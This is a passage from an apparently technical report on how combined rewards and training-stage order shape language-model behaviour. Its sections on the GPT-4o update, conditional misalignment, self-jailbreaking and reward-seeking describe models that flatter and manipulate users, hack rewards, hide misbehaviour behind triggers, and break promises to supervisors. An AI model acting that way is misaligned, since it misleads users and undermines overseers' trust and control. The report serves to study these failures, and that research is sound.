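Their remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before that last step, the prompt with totals 0 and 1 still gives ±0.71, but the prompt with totals 0 and 2 gives ±1.41. Liu and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two prompts, but models trained that way never learned the format.

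Group normalisation can also cancel the effect of a weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, but four are short. The short attempts score 0.1 and the long ones 0, which normalise to +1 and −1. A brevity weight of 0.5 would have given the same values. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal with a small weight can therefore control the whole update on problems the model can't yet solve.

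Differences in variance matter on other problems too. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so a reward that varies widely contributes most of the differences between responses, which a list of equal weights would not show. In a worked example with three rewards, Hu and colleagues show that one supplies 91% of the total variance because its standard deviation is about nine times that of the others.

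Normalising each reward separately removes the original difference in scale but creates a new one, because each reward's effective weight becomes w/σ, its stated weight divided by its standard deviation. If the normalisation runs over a whole batch, a yes-or-no reward that half of responses earn has σ = 0.5, and one that 99% of responses earn has σ ≈ 0.1. With equal stated weights, earning the second reward counts five times as much as earning the first.

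Correlation between rewards matters as well. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the covariance between the weighted sum and any one normalised reward, k:

w_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j ρ_jk

Here, ρ_jk is the correlation between rewards j and k. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.0, length has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.6. The weighted sum then has a covariance of 1.18 with accuracy and 0.90 with length. A response that scores well on length therefore tends to gain about three-quarters as much as one that scores well on accuracy, even though length has less than a third of the weight. In the paper's tool-calling runs with batch normalisation of the rewards, the overlap between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the plain weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

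Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the developer means by a weight. Olaleye and colleagues note that if a weight states how much a point of that reward is worth, correlation calls for no correction. Someone who wants to predict a disposition has to ask a different question. For weak optimisation, the covariance formula from the previous section extends to

change in sycophancy ≈ β Σ w_k Cov(sycophancy, r_k)

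A reward signal's contribution to sycophancy is its weight, w_k, times its covariance with sycophancy, so the weights alone don't show which signals promote sycophancy. If each signal is normalised separately, w_k is replaced by w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the signal's standard deviation.

Correcting for correlation between rewards can train a model against one of them. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the overlap between rewards before applying the weights. With two rewards weighted 1.0 and 0.3, the second ends up with a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correlation reached about 0.98, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because the method was training the model to break the required format.

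### When the total rises and the task gets worse

Over-optimising a combined reward can damage the behaviour the developer cares about most. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* describes the same pattern in an agent with a five-part reward. Around step 1302, the agent's scores for good conduct were still rising as its accuracy declined.

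Li and colleagues explain that this happens because a short answer is easy to produce and always earns the brevity reward, whereas an attempt to solve the problem earns the correctness reward only sometimes. If a long worked solution is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average, while a bare guess earns at least 1. The researchers also prove that in a simplified setting with two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO always converges on the easier behaviour if the rule for combining the rewards treats them symmetrically, even if the model starts out favouring the harder behaviour.

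Their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match this prediction. After training on correctness alone, the model solved 63.4% of test problems in at least one of four attempts, with responses averaging 310 tokens. Adding an equally weighted reward for staying under 200 tokens cut the average response to 9 tokens and the success rate to 22.0%. Changing the weights to 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity left the success rate about the same, at 21.3%. Those weights would favour the worked solution if the model solved every problem 60% of the time, so the collapse is probably due partly to hard problems where normalisation cancels the weight.

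A weight that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. In another test, Li and colleagues added a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers, even though these were correct on only about 5% of problems. With a weight of 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model kept almost all its accuracy, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers nearly every time. Constraints and separate normalisation did not reliably help, so GDPO's remedy for lost information can't be relied on to stop a model from pursuing the easier reward.

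Gating worked much better. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems with responses averaging 175 tokens. Liu and colleagues had tried a similar gate on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A gate requires one reward that deserves priority and a clear threshold for meeting it, and correctness in mathematics fits these requirements better than candour in conversation does.

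Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the combination, because each reward is reasonable on its own. In this report's terms, many of them look more like failures of a single component that needed a better test. A brevity reward used alone would also teach a model to write bare guesses, and Li and colleagues use short runs on each reward alone to decide which one to trust. After 300 steps, the added rewards had moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far from their starting point as the correctness reward had, measured in KL divergence per token. The combination matters because developers expect the correctness reward to limit the other one's effect, and it fails to.

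### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI says that for each update it often tests many small training changes independently, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before launch. The training consists of SFT followed by reinforcement learning with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response.

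The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback, like rater preferences, can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

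The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. It chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

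The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Employees later described a clearer warning. According to a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal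 test result, but they differ on how much OpenAI knew. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

OpenAI promised to change its review process. It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

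### What caused the change in GPT-4o

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no ablations, so at least three possibilities remain: the primary reward lost influence as other signals accumulated, the thumbs signal alone caused the problem, or two or more changes interacted.

OpenAI's main argument for a combined cause is that each change had looked beneficial individually. This is weak evidence because OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy evaluation, so a single change could have made the model much more sycophantic and still have looked beneficial. The A/B tests were also a poor check because they tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly measured the same approval that the new reward trained the model to get.

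OpenAI's explanation is also incomplete. A new reward can weaken an old one in the ways described above, but memory and fresher data aren't rewards, and OpenAI doesn't say how they would weaken one. Fresher data could have changed how often the model agreed with users at the start of training, which would change the effect of the same reward.

Several sources support blaming the thumbs signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published before the longer post, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not mention a combination of changes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, interprets even the longer post as blaming the thumbs signal. Experiments also support the idea that user feedback is dangerous as a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*,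 Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behave well with the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, comes closer to the comparison that OpenAI's post lacks. It compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They differed in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a third reward, which predicted whether a user would react to a response with a heart. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The models became more bubbly, and helpfulness scores fell further as the weight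 increased. With too much optimisation, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

One approval signal was therefore enough to change a production model's tone and make it less helpful, with no change to memory or data. A bubbly tone isn't the same as sycophancy, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth increases agreement with false beliefs. The experiment also can't separate the signal's direct effect from the effect of diluting the other rewards. Helpfulness and safety kept their stated weights, but their combined share of the total fell from 100% to 77%, and Han and colleagues say that the heart reward left less optimisation for the other two. A fourth version with an irrelevant reward at a weight of 0.3 would have shown how much of the loss in helpfulness came from dilution.

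A true interaction is plausible too, most obviously between memory and the thumbs signal. Memory gives the model information about what a user believes, and rewarding approval encourages the model to use it, much as rewarding correct answers encouraged copying users' hints in the arithmetic experiment. OpenAI says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This shows that personal context can increase sycophancy in a finished model, but not that memory and the thumbs reward interacted during GPT-4o's training.

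Other critics focus on OpenAI's testing. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, another summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that some AI experts were shocked that OpenAI had not fully tested ChatGPT for sycophancy. This criticism is compatible with any of the three causes because it explains why OpenAI released the model, whereas the dispute over the thumbs signal is about why training made the model sycophantic.

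Two more training runs would have helped tell the causes apart. One would have added only the thumbs signal to the previous recipe, and the other would have included every change except the thumbs signal.

| Cause | Thumbs signal only | Everything except the thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs signal alone | Full increase in sycophancy | No increase |
| Many signals weakening the primary reward | Part of the increase | Part of the increase |
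| Interaction between the thumbs signal and another change | Little or no increase | Little or no increase |

The comparison would have to use log-odds as well as percentage points, as the example with three additions shows. It would also need a measurement of the earlier model, which also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and to revise how it collects and uses feedback. In the longer post, it added the changes to testing and communication. These measures could make a similar failure less likely, but OpenAI did not promise in either post to run ablations to identify which change or combination of changes was responsible.

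## Why the order of training stages matters

Rewards interact within a single stage, but most recipes run several stages in a row. The order effect is the difference between a model trained on stage A then stage B and one trained on B then A. Both recipes contain the same components, so a reviewer who approves components one at a time can't tell the recipes apart.

Because the rates with A alone, B alone and neither are the same whichever stage comes first, the order effect on a behaviour equals the interaction in one order minus the interaction in the other. If order matters, at least one order has an interaction, and no change of scale can remove the interaction from both orders.

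### Two gradient steps

A gradient step moves the model's weights, θ, a short distance in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two losses at the starting weights, and η_A and η_B their learning rates. If the gradients stayed fixed, the weights would move by −η_A g_A − η_B g_B in either order. But the first step changes the weights, and the second gradient changes with them. The Hessian H_B, the matrix of second derivatives of loss B, describes how g_B varies as the weights move. After a step on A, the gradient of B is approximately

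g_B − η_A H_B g_A

so a step on A followed by a step on B ends at

θ_AB ≈ θ − η_A g_A − η_B g_B + η_A η_B H_B g_A

Swapping the labels gives θ_BA, and subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η_A η_B (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The first term in the brackets measures how much a step on A changes the gradient of B, and the second measures how much a step on B changes the gradient of A. The order of the stages matters when these two terms differ.

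A model with a single weight, θ, that starts at 0.5 gives a simple example. Loss A is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and loss B is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. With one step on each loss and both learning rates at 0.1, A then B ends at 0.505 and B then A ends at 0.495. The difference of 0.01 matches the formula. After ten steps on each loss, the two orders end at 0.712 and 0.288. After a hundred steps on each, they end almost exactly at 1 and 0, so the first stage has almost no effect on the final weight.

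The last stage determines the outcome in this example because both losses depend on the same weight. A language model has billions of weights, and stage A can move many of them in directions that barely affect stage B's loss. H_B g_A is then close to zero, and those changes remain after stage B. Later training can therefore overwrite one effect of an earlier stage and leave another intact.

The formula covers two small steps of plain gradient descent. Real training stages take hundreds or thousands of steps and use optimisers that rescale the gradients, so the formula explains where order effects come from but does not predict their size.

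### Stages that train on the model's own output

Order also matters for a reason that is larger in practice: reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation train on text the model generates, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later stage trains on.

Suppose the model produces some behaviour in 0.1% of its attempts, and each prompt gets 16 attempts. Only about 1.6% of prompts will have even one example for reinforcement learning to strengthen. If an SFT stage first raises the rate to 10%, about 81% of prompts will have at least one, with the same reward and the same prompts.

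Geodesic, a research group that studies how the model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, built a toy model of this effect. The model chooses among a few actions. At each step, the score (or logit) that sets an action's probability changes in proportion to

π_i (r_i − r̄)

where π_i is the probability of the action, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward. If two actions earn the same top reward, the more likely one gets the larger push, so its lead over the other keeps growing. Training ends up favouring whichever action the model already preferred, although the reward is indifferent between them.

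The starting point can outweigh a difference in reward for a while. In one of Geodesic's cases, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeds. Suppose the model starts with 8% honest attempts, 2% cheating and 90% failures. The average reward is 0.084, and training at first pushes the model towards honest attempts about three times as strongly as towards cheating. But as honest attempts take over, the average reward approaches 0.8, so they lose their advantage over the average while cheating keeps an advantage of 0.2. With enough training, the model learns to cheat anyway.

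Chance also affects the outcome of training. Geodesic simulated training in a toy model with small batches and large steps. Runs that started with two equally likely, equally rewarded actions ended up with very different probabilities for those actions, depending on which one the first few samples happened to include. In another version of the model, aligned and misaligned motives both complete the training task but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of the two motives had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside the training task. Geodesic warns that these results don't prove that language models behave the same way, and the exact dynamics depend on how the toy model represents its choices.

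### Distillation before and after reinforcement learning

Acikgoz and colleagues measured the effect of earlier stages in real models. Their student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that averaged 18.9% across seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The teacher for on-policy distillation was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 42.1%.

RLVR raised the student to 38.5%, within 3.6 points of the teacher, but distillation from that teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. A brief SFT stage on the teacher's correct solutions improved the student much less than RLVR did by itself, but it raised the student's best score during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented most of the later decline.

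| Stages applied to the base student | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 29.2% |
| RLVR, then distillation | 28.4% |
| Brief SFT, then distillation | 35.3% |
| SFT, then RLVR | 33.4–36.8% |
| Distillation, then RLVR | 38.5–43.1% |

The student that had been through RLVR finished with almost the same accuracy as the one that hadn't, so distillation erased almost all of the earlier gain. This may be because the distillation signal doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. For each token the student writes, the signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A student that has learned to solve a problem differently from the teacher will write tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, and training makes those tokens rarer even in a correct solution. The student did move closer to the teacher as its accuracy fell.

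Two rows of the table contain the same two stages in opposite orders, and their results differ by 10 to 15 points. This is close to a direct measurement of the effect of order, but Acikgoz and colleagues used one set of problems for the first stage and another for the final stage, and the stages varied in length.

They also ran a four-way comparison that can measure an interaction. Distillation alone gave 29.2%. Warming up the student with SFT gave 35.3%, improving the teacher with RLVR gave 42.2%, and doing both gave 43.8%. The increase from doing both was 4.5 points smaller than the sum of the separate increases, and the interaction is also negative in log-odds. The SFT examples in the combined run came from the improved teacher, so the SFT stage wasn't quite the same as in the run with SFT alone.

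All of these figures measure capability, mostly in one small student model. The experiments don't show whether a model's values are easier or harder to overwrite than its skill at mathematics.

### Benign training after harmful training

If the last training stage usually determines a model's disposition, a developer could remove a bad disposition by training on good behaviour afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conditional misalignment* on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without any warning. Models trained this way give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat.

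GPT-4o almost stopped giving misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and it scored about the same as the original model on a truthfulness benchmark. But with a system prompt requiring the answer as a Python string, a format similar to that of the insecure code examples, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

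The ratio looks more dramatic than the underlying counts. The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and a tenth of that is about one. The misbehaviour was also concentrated in two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a different benign dataset and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the effect is probably real, but very little misbehaviour remained in this experiment.

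When GPT-4o was trained in a single stage on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Putting the benign data last seems to have removed far more of the hidden misbehaviour than mixing it in did, though the comparison is rough because the amounts of data differ.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

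Anthropic reported a similar result in November 2025 from a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards in reinforcement learning environments like those the company uses in production. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment survived later RLHF in some contexts. That setting is much closer to how models are actually trained than fine-tuning on insecure code is.

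The gradient formula suggests an explanation. Training on ordinary chat examples adjusts the weights that affect ordinary chat. If the weights that produce misbehaviour under a coding prompt have little effect on the loss for chat examples, the later stage will change them very little. Scores on a standard test made of ordinary questions would then improve much faster than the model's behaviour as a whole.

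### Reasoning training after safety training

In practice, it is more common for a developer to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests first, and for someone to train it later to reason about mathematics or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, used 313 clearly harmful requests to compare published reasoning models with the safety-trained models they came from. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60 to 95%.

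Ordinary fine-tuning is known to erode refusals, but these models still recognised the harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95 to 99% unsafe. Yong and Bach attribute 20 to 60% of the harmful answers to what they call self-jailbreaking, in which the model's written reasoning supplies an innocent explanation that the user never offered. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

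Nothing in the reasoning data taught the excuse directly. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only about 1,000 science and puzzle problems, none of which contained phrases such as "maybe the user". In the 7-billion-parameter version, measured internal activity shifted strongly towards compliance after reasoning training. As the model reasoned through the excuses, its internal signal that the request was harmful weakened. A reviewer who read every training example and confirmed that the model still recognised dangerous requests would have found no problem.

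The pattern appeared in models trained with SFT, with reinforcement learning and with both, so it doesn't depend on one method. But Yong and Bach studied finished models that different developers had trained in different ways, and they did not run the same two stages in both orders. Their results therefore show that later reasoning training can weaken earlier safety training, but can't show whether the safety training would have worked better if it had come last.

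### The same stage applied to different models

Some stages improve one disposition and worsen another, depending on the model they start from. Consistency training methods teach a model to give similar outputs when the prompt, format or sampling procedure changes. They need no human labels, and making a model agree with itself sounds harmless. Africa and Mani tested seven of these methods at the UK AI Security Institute for their paper *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026).

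The researchers started with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 flawed models. They then applied consistency training. One method generated three responses to each prompt and trained the model on the one it was most confident in. Another asked the model to revise its own draft and trained it on the revision.

Consistency training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. In sycophantic models, however, every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

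Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes misalignment more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be misaligned, and rarer if they are less likely to be. The best-of-N result from Shapira and colleagues follows the same pattern. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are sycophantic. If these are always the ones it is most confident in, choosing the most confident of three gives a sycophantic response 49% of the time. If they are always the ones it is least confident in, this happens 0.8% of the time. Both cases score responses by confidence and differ only in the model that produces them.

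Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning models on their own outputs, without selecting among them, produced much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani interpret these results to mean that consistency training weakens misbehaviour that varies from one sample or prompt to the next and reinforces misbehaviour that is stable.

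The starting models are artificial, which limits how far the result carries over. The sycophantic models, for example, had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic questions from examples where the user was always right, but were tested with wrong answers. Africa and Mani also tested each model for the flaw they had given it. A real assistant may have mild versions of several flaws at once, and it isn't clear that consistency training would reduce one and increase another in the same model.

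### Reward-seeking after capability training

Reinforcement learning may also change the reasons for a model's good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

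They change the model's beliefs and check whether its behaviour follows. They generate thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, describing a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model sides with the grader, the two copies will behave differently. The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like, say, double quotation marks in code might reasonably conclude that users like them too.

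Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with neutral matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints are just better at learning from documents, because then the effect should have grown for every pairing. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

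They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The extra reinforcement learning widened the gap in promise-breaking between copies with the two beliefs from 16 points to 78. This 62-point interaction between the training and the belief about the grader is also large in log-odds. The training cut promise-breaking from 24% to 9% in copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, but more than doubled it in copies with the other belief. Someone who tested only the first group would miss the increase and conclude that the training had made the model more trustworthy.

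The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents discuss honesty at length, which probably discouraged promise-breaking under both beliefs. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, also found a small gap early in training and a large one late. But all the checkpoints come from one training run, with no comparison run that used different rewards. They also lack the safety training that a developer would normally add before release.

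The effect of that safety training is an open question. Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders reward good behaviour in certain settings, and behave differently elsewhere. They cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If this holds more widely, the same safety stage would be less effective after a long stretch of capability training than before it.

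### The case for the usual order

The textbook order is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR). *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste with a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgment with a program as the judge.

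SFT comes first to give reinforcement learning some behaviour to strengthen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) first tried reinforcement learning without SFT, but the model exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the paper added a short SFT stage on examples of reasoning to fix this. Preference optimisation comes next because comparisons are most useful between responses that the model might plausibly write. Reinforcement learning comes last partly because it is expensive and benefits from a strong starting point, and partly because developers expect training on mathematics and code to improve those skills without changing the assistant's manner.

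The argument for starting with SFT is fairly strong, but it supports a brief SFT stage more than a long one. In the experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, the benefit of SFT before distillation levelled off after 75 to 150 steps. Students that went into RLVR from distillation also ended up more accurate than students that went into it from SFT, even though both groups began RLVR at about the same level. And if Geodesic's toy model generalizes, the SFT examples both help reinforcement learning get started and influence which of several equally rewarded habits it strengthens, including habits unrelated to the task.

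The expectation that reinforcement learning will leave dispositions unchanged is much less well supported. It roughly held for sycophancy in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, where Blank and colleagues found that RLVR changed the rate of switching to a wrong answer by less than two points. But it was badly wrong for refusals in the models Yong and Bach tested, and the o3 checkpoints also became more sensitive to the grader as training went on.

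If safety or preference training comes last, as RLHF does in Rufus-Air, no later stage can undo it. But the experiments on insecure code suggest that a final benign stage can leave some misbehaviour in contexts it doesn't cover, and a model that has become reward-seeking may learn the wrong lesson from that stage. None of these studies trained a model on a safety stage and a capability stage in both orders and compared the resulting dispositions, so we can't say which order is safer.

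Yong and Bach found a remedy that avoids the choice. They added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the reasoning data for s1.1, so the model learned both in the same stage. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning ability. This small fix is promising, but the evidence for it comes from standard benchmarks, and the models trained on insecure code also looked safe on standard questions.

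## When one stage's outputs become the next stage's training data

Developers often save a model's rollouts and, as with DeepSeek-R1, reuse the best ones as SFT examples or preference data for the same model or its successor. A model trained on this text can pick up a habit that an earlier model learned from a reward, even if the later model's training never included that reward.

### How the loop works

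Suppose a developer rewards a playful style, and a few of the playful rollouts happen to contain a pet word. If the word is more common in high-scoring rollouts than in the rest, reinforcement learning makes the model use it more. The developer then saves high-scoring rollouts as SFT examples. The next model learns the word from these examples, so it starts reinforcement learning using it more often than its predecessor did. Its own rollouts contain the word even more often, and the cycle repeats.

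In an invented example, a word appears in 0.1% of a model's responses. Each round of reinforcement learning triples the word's odds, and the next model, trained on the outputs, starts at the new rate. Over four rounds, the rate rises to 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.6% and then 7.5%. Few reviewers would notice the first increase, which is only 0.2 percentage points. If the developer removes the reward after the third round but still trains the next model on the saved rollouts, that model starts at 2.6%.

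A KL penalty doesn't stop this growth, because each round starts from a model that already has more of the habit. Mixing in other data helps. If rollouts make up only a third of the SFT examples and the rest never contain the word, the dilution roughly cancels the tripling and the habit stops growing.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that probably spread in this way. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

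Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

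This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not in others, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A reviewer who measured the change in percentage points could easily have missed this. If rates of 2% and 0.02% both triple, the first rises by 4 points and the second by 0.04, so the habit seems confined to the first setting.

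OpenAI also searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI's staff noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons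 and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. Such an instruction can suppress the habit in one product, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, which rollouts the Nerdy reward favoured, and how mentions changed during training. It concluded that "the evidence suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training to other contexts. Mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which supports this inference because the same weights produce both kinds of response.

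The evidence for the reuse of rollouts is weaker. OpenAI says that later training can spread a tic if it reuses a model's outputs, and that GPT-5.5's SFT data contained the creature words. It does not say how many of those examples came from Nerdy rollouts, or whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward. It also reports no ablation, such as a training run without the creature examples. The Decoder nevertheless presents the feedback loop as the established cause.

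A similar pattern can arise in a controlled experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on responses that all mentioned goblins. They varied the system prompt during training, including one prompt that was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins afterward.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
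|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

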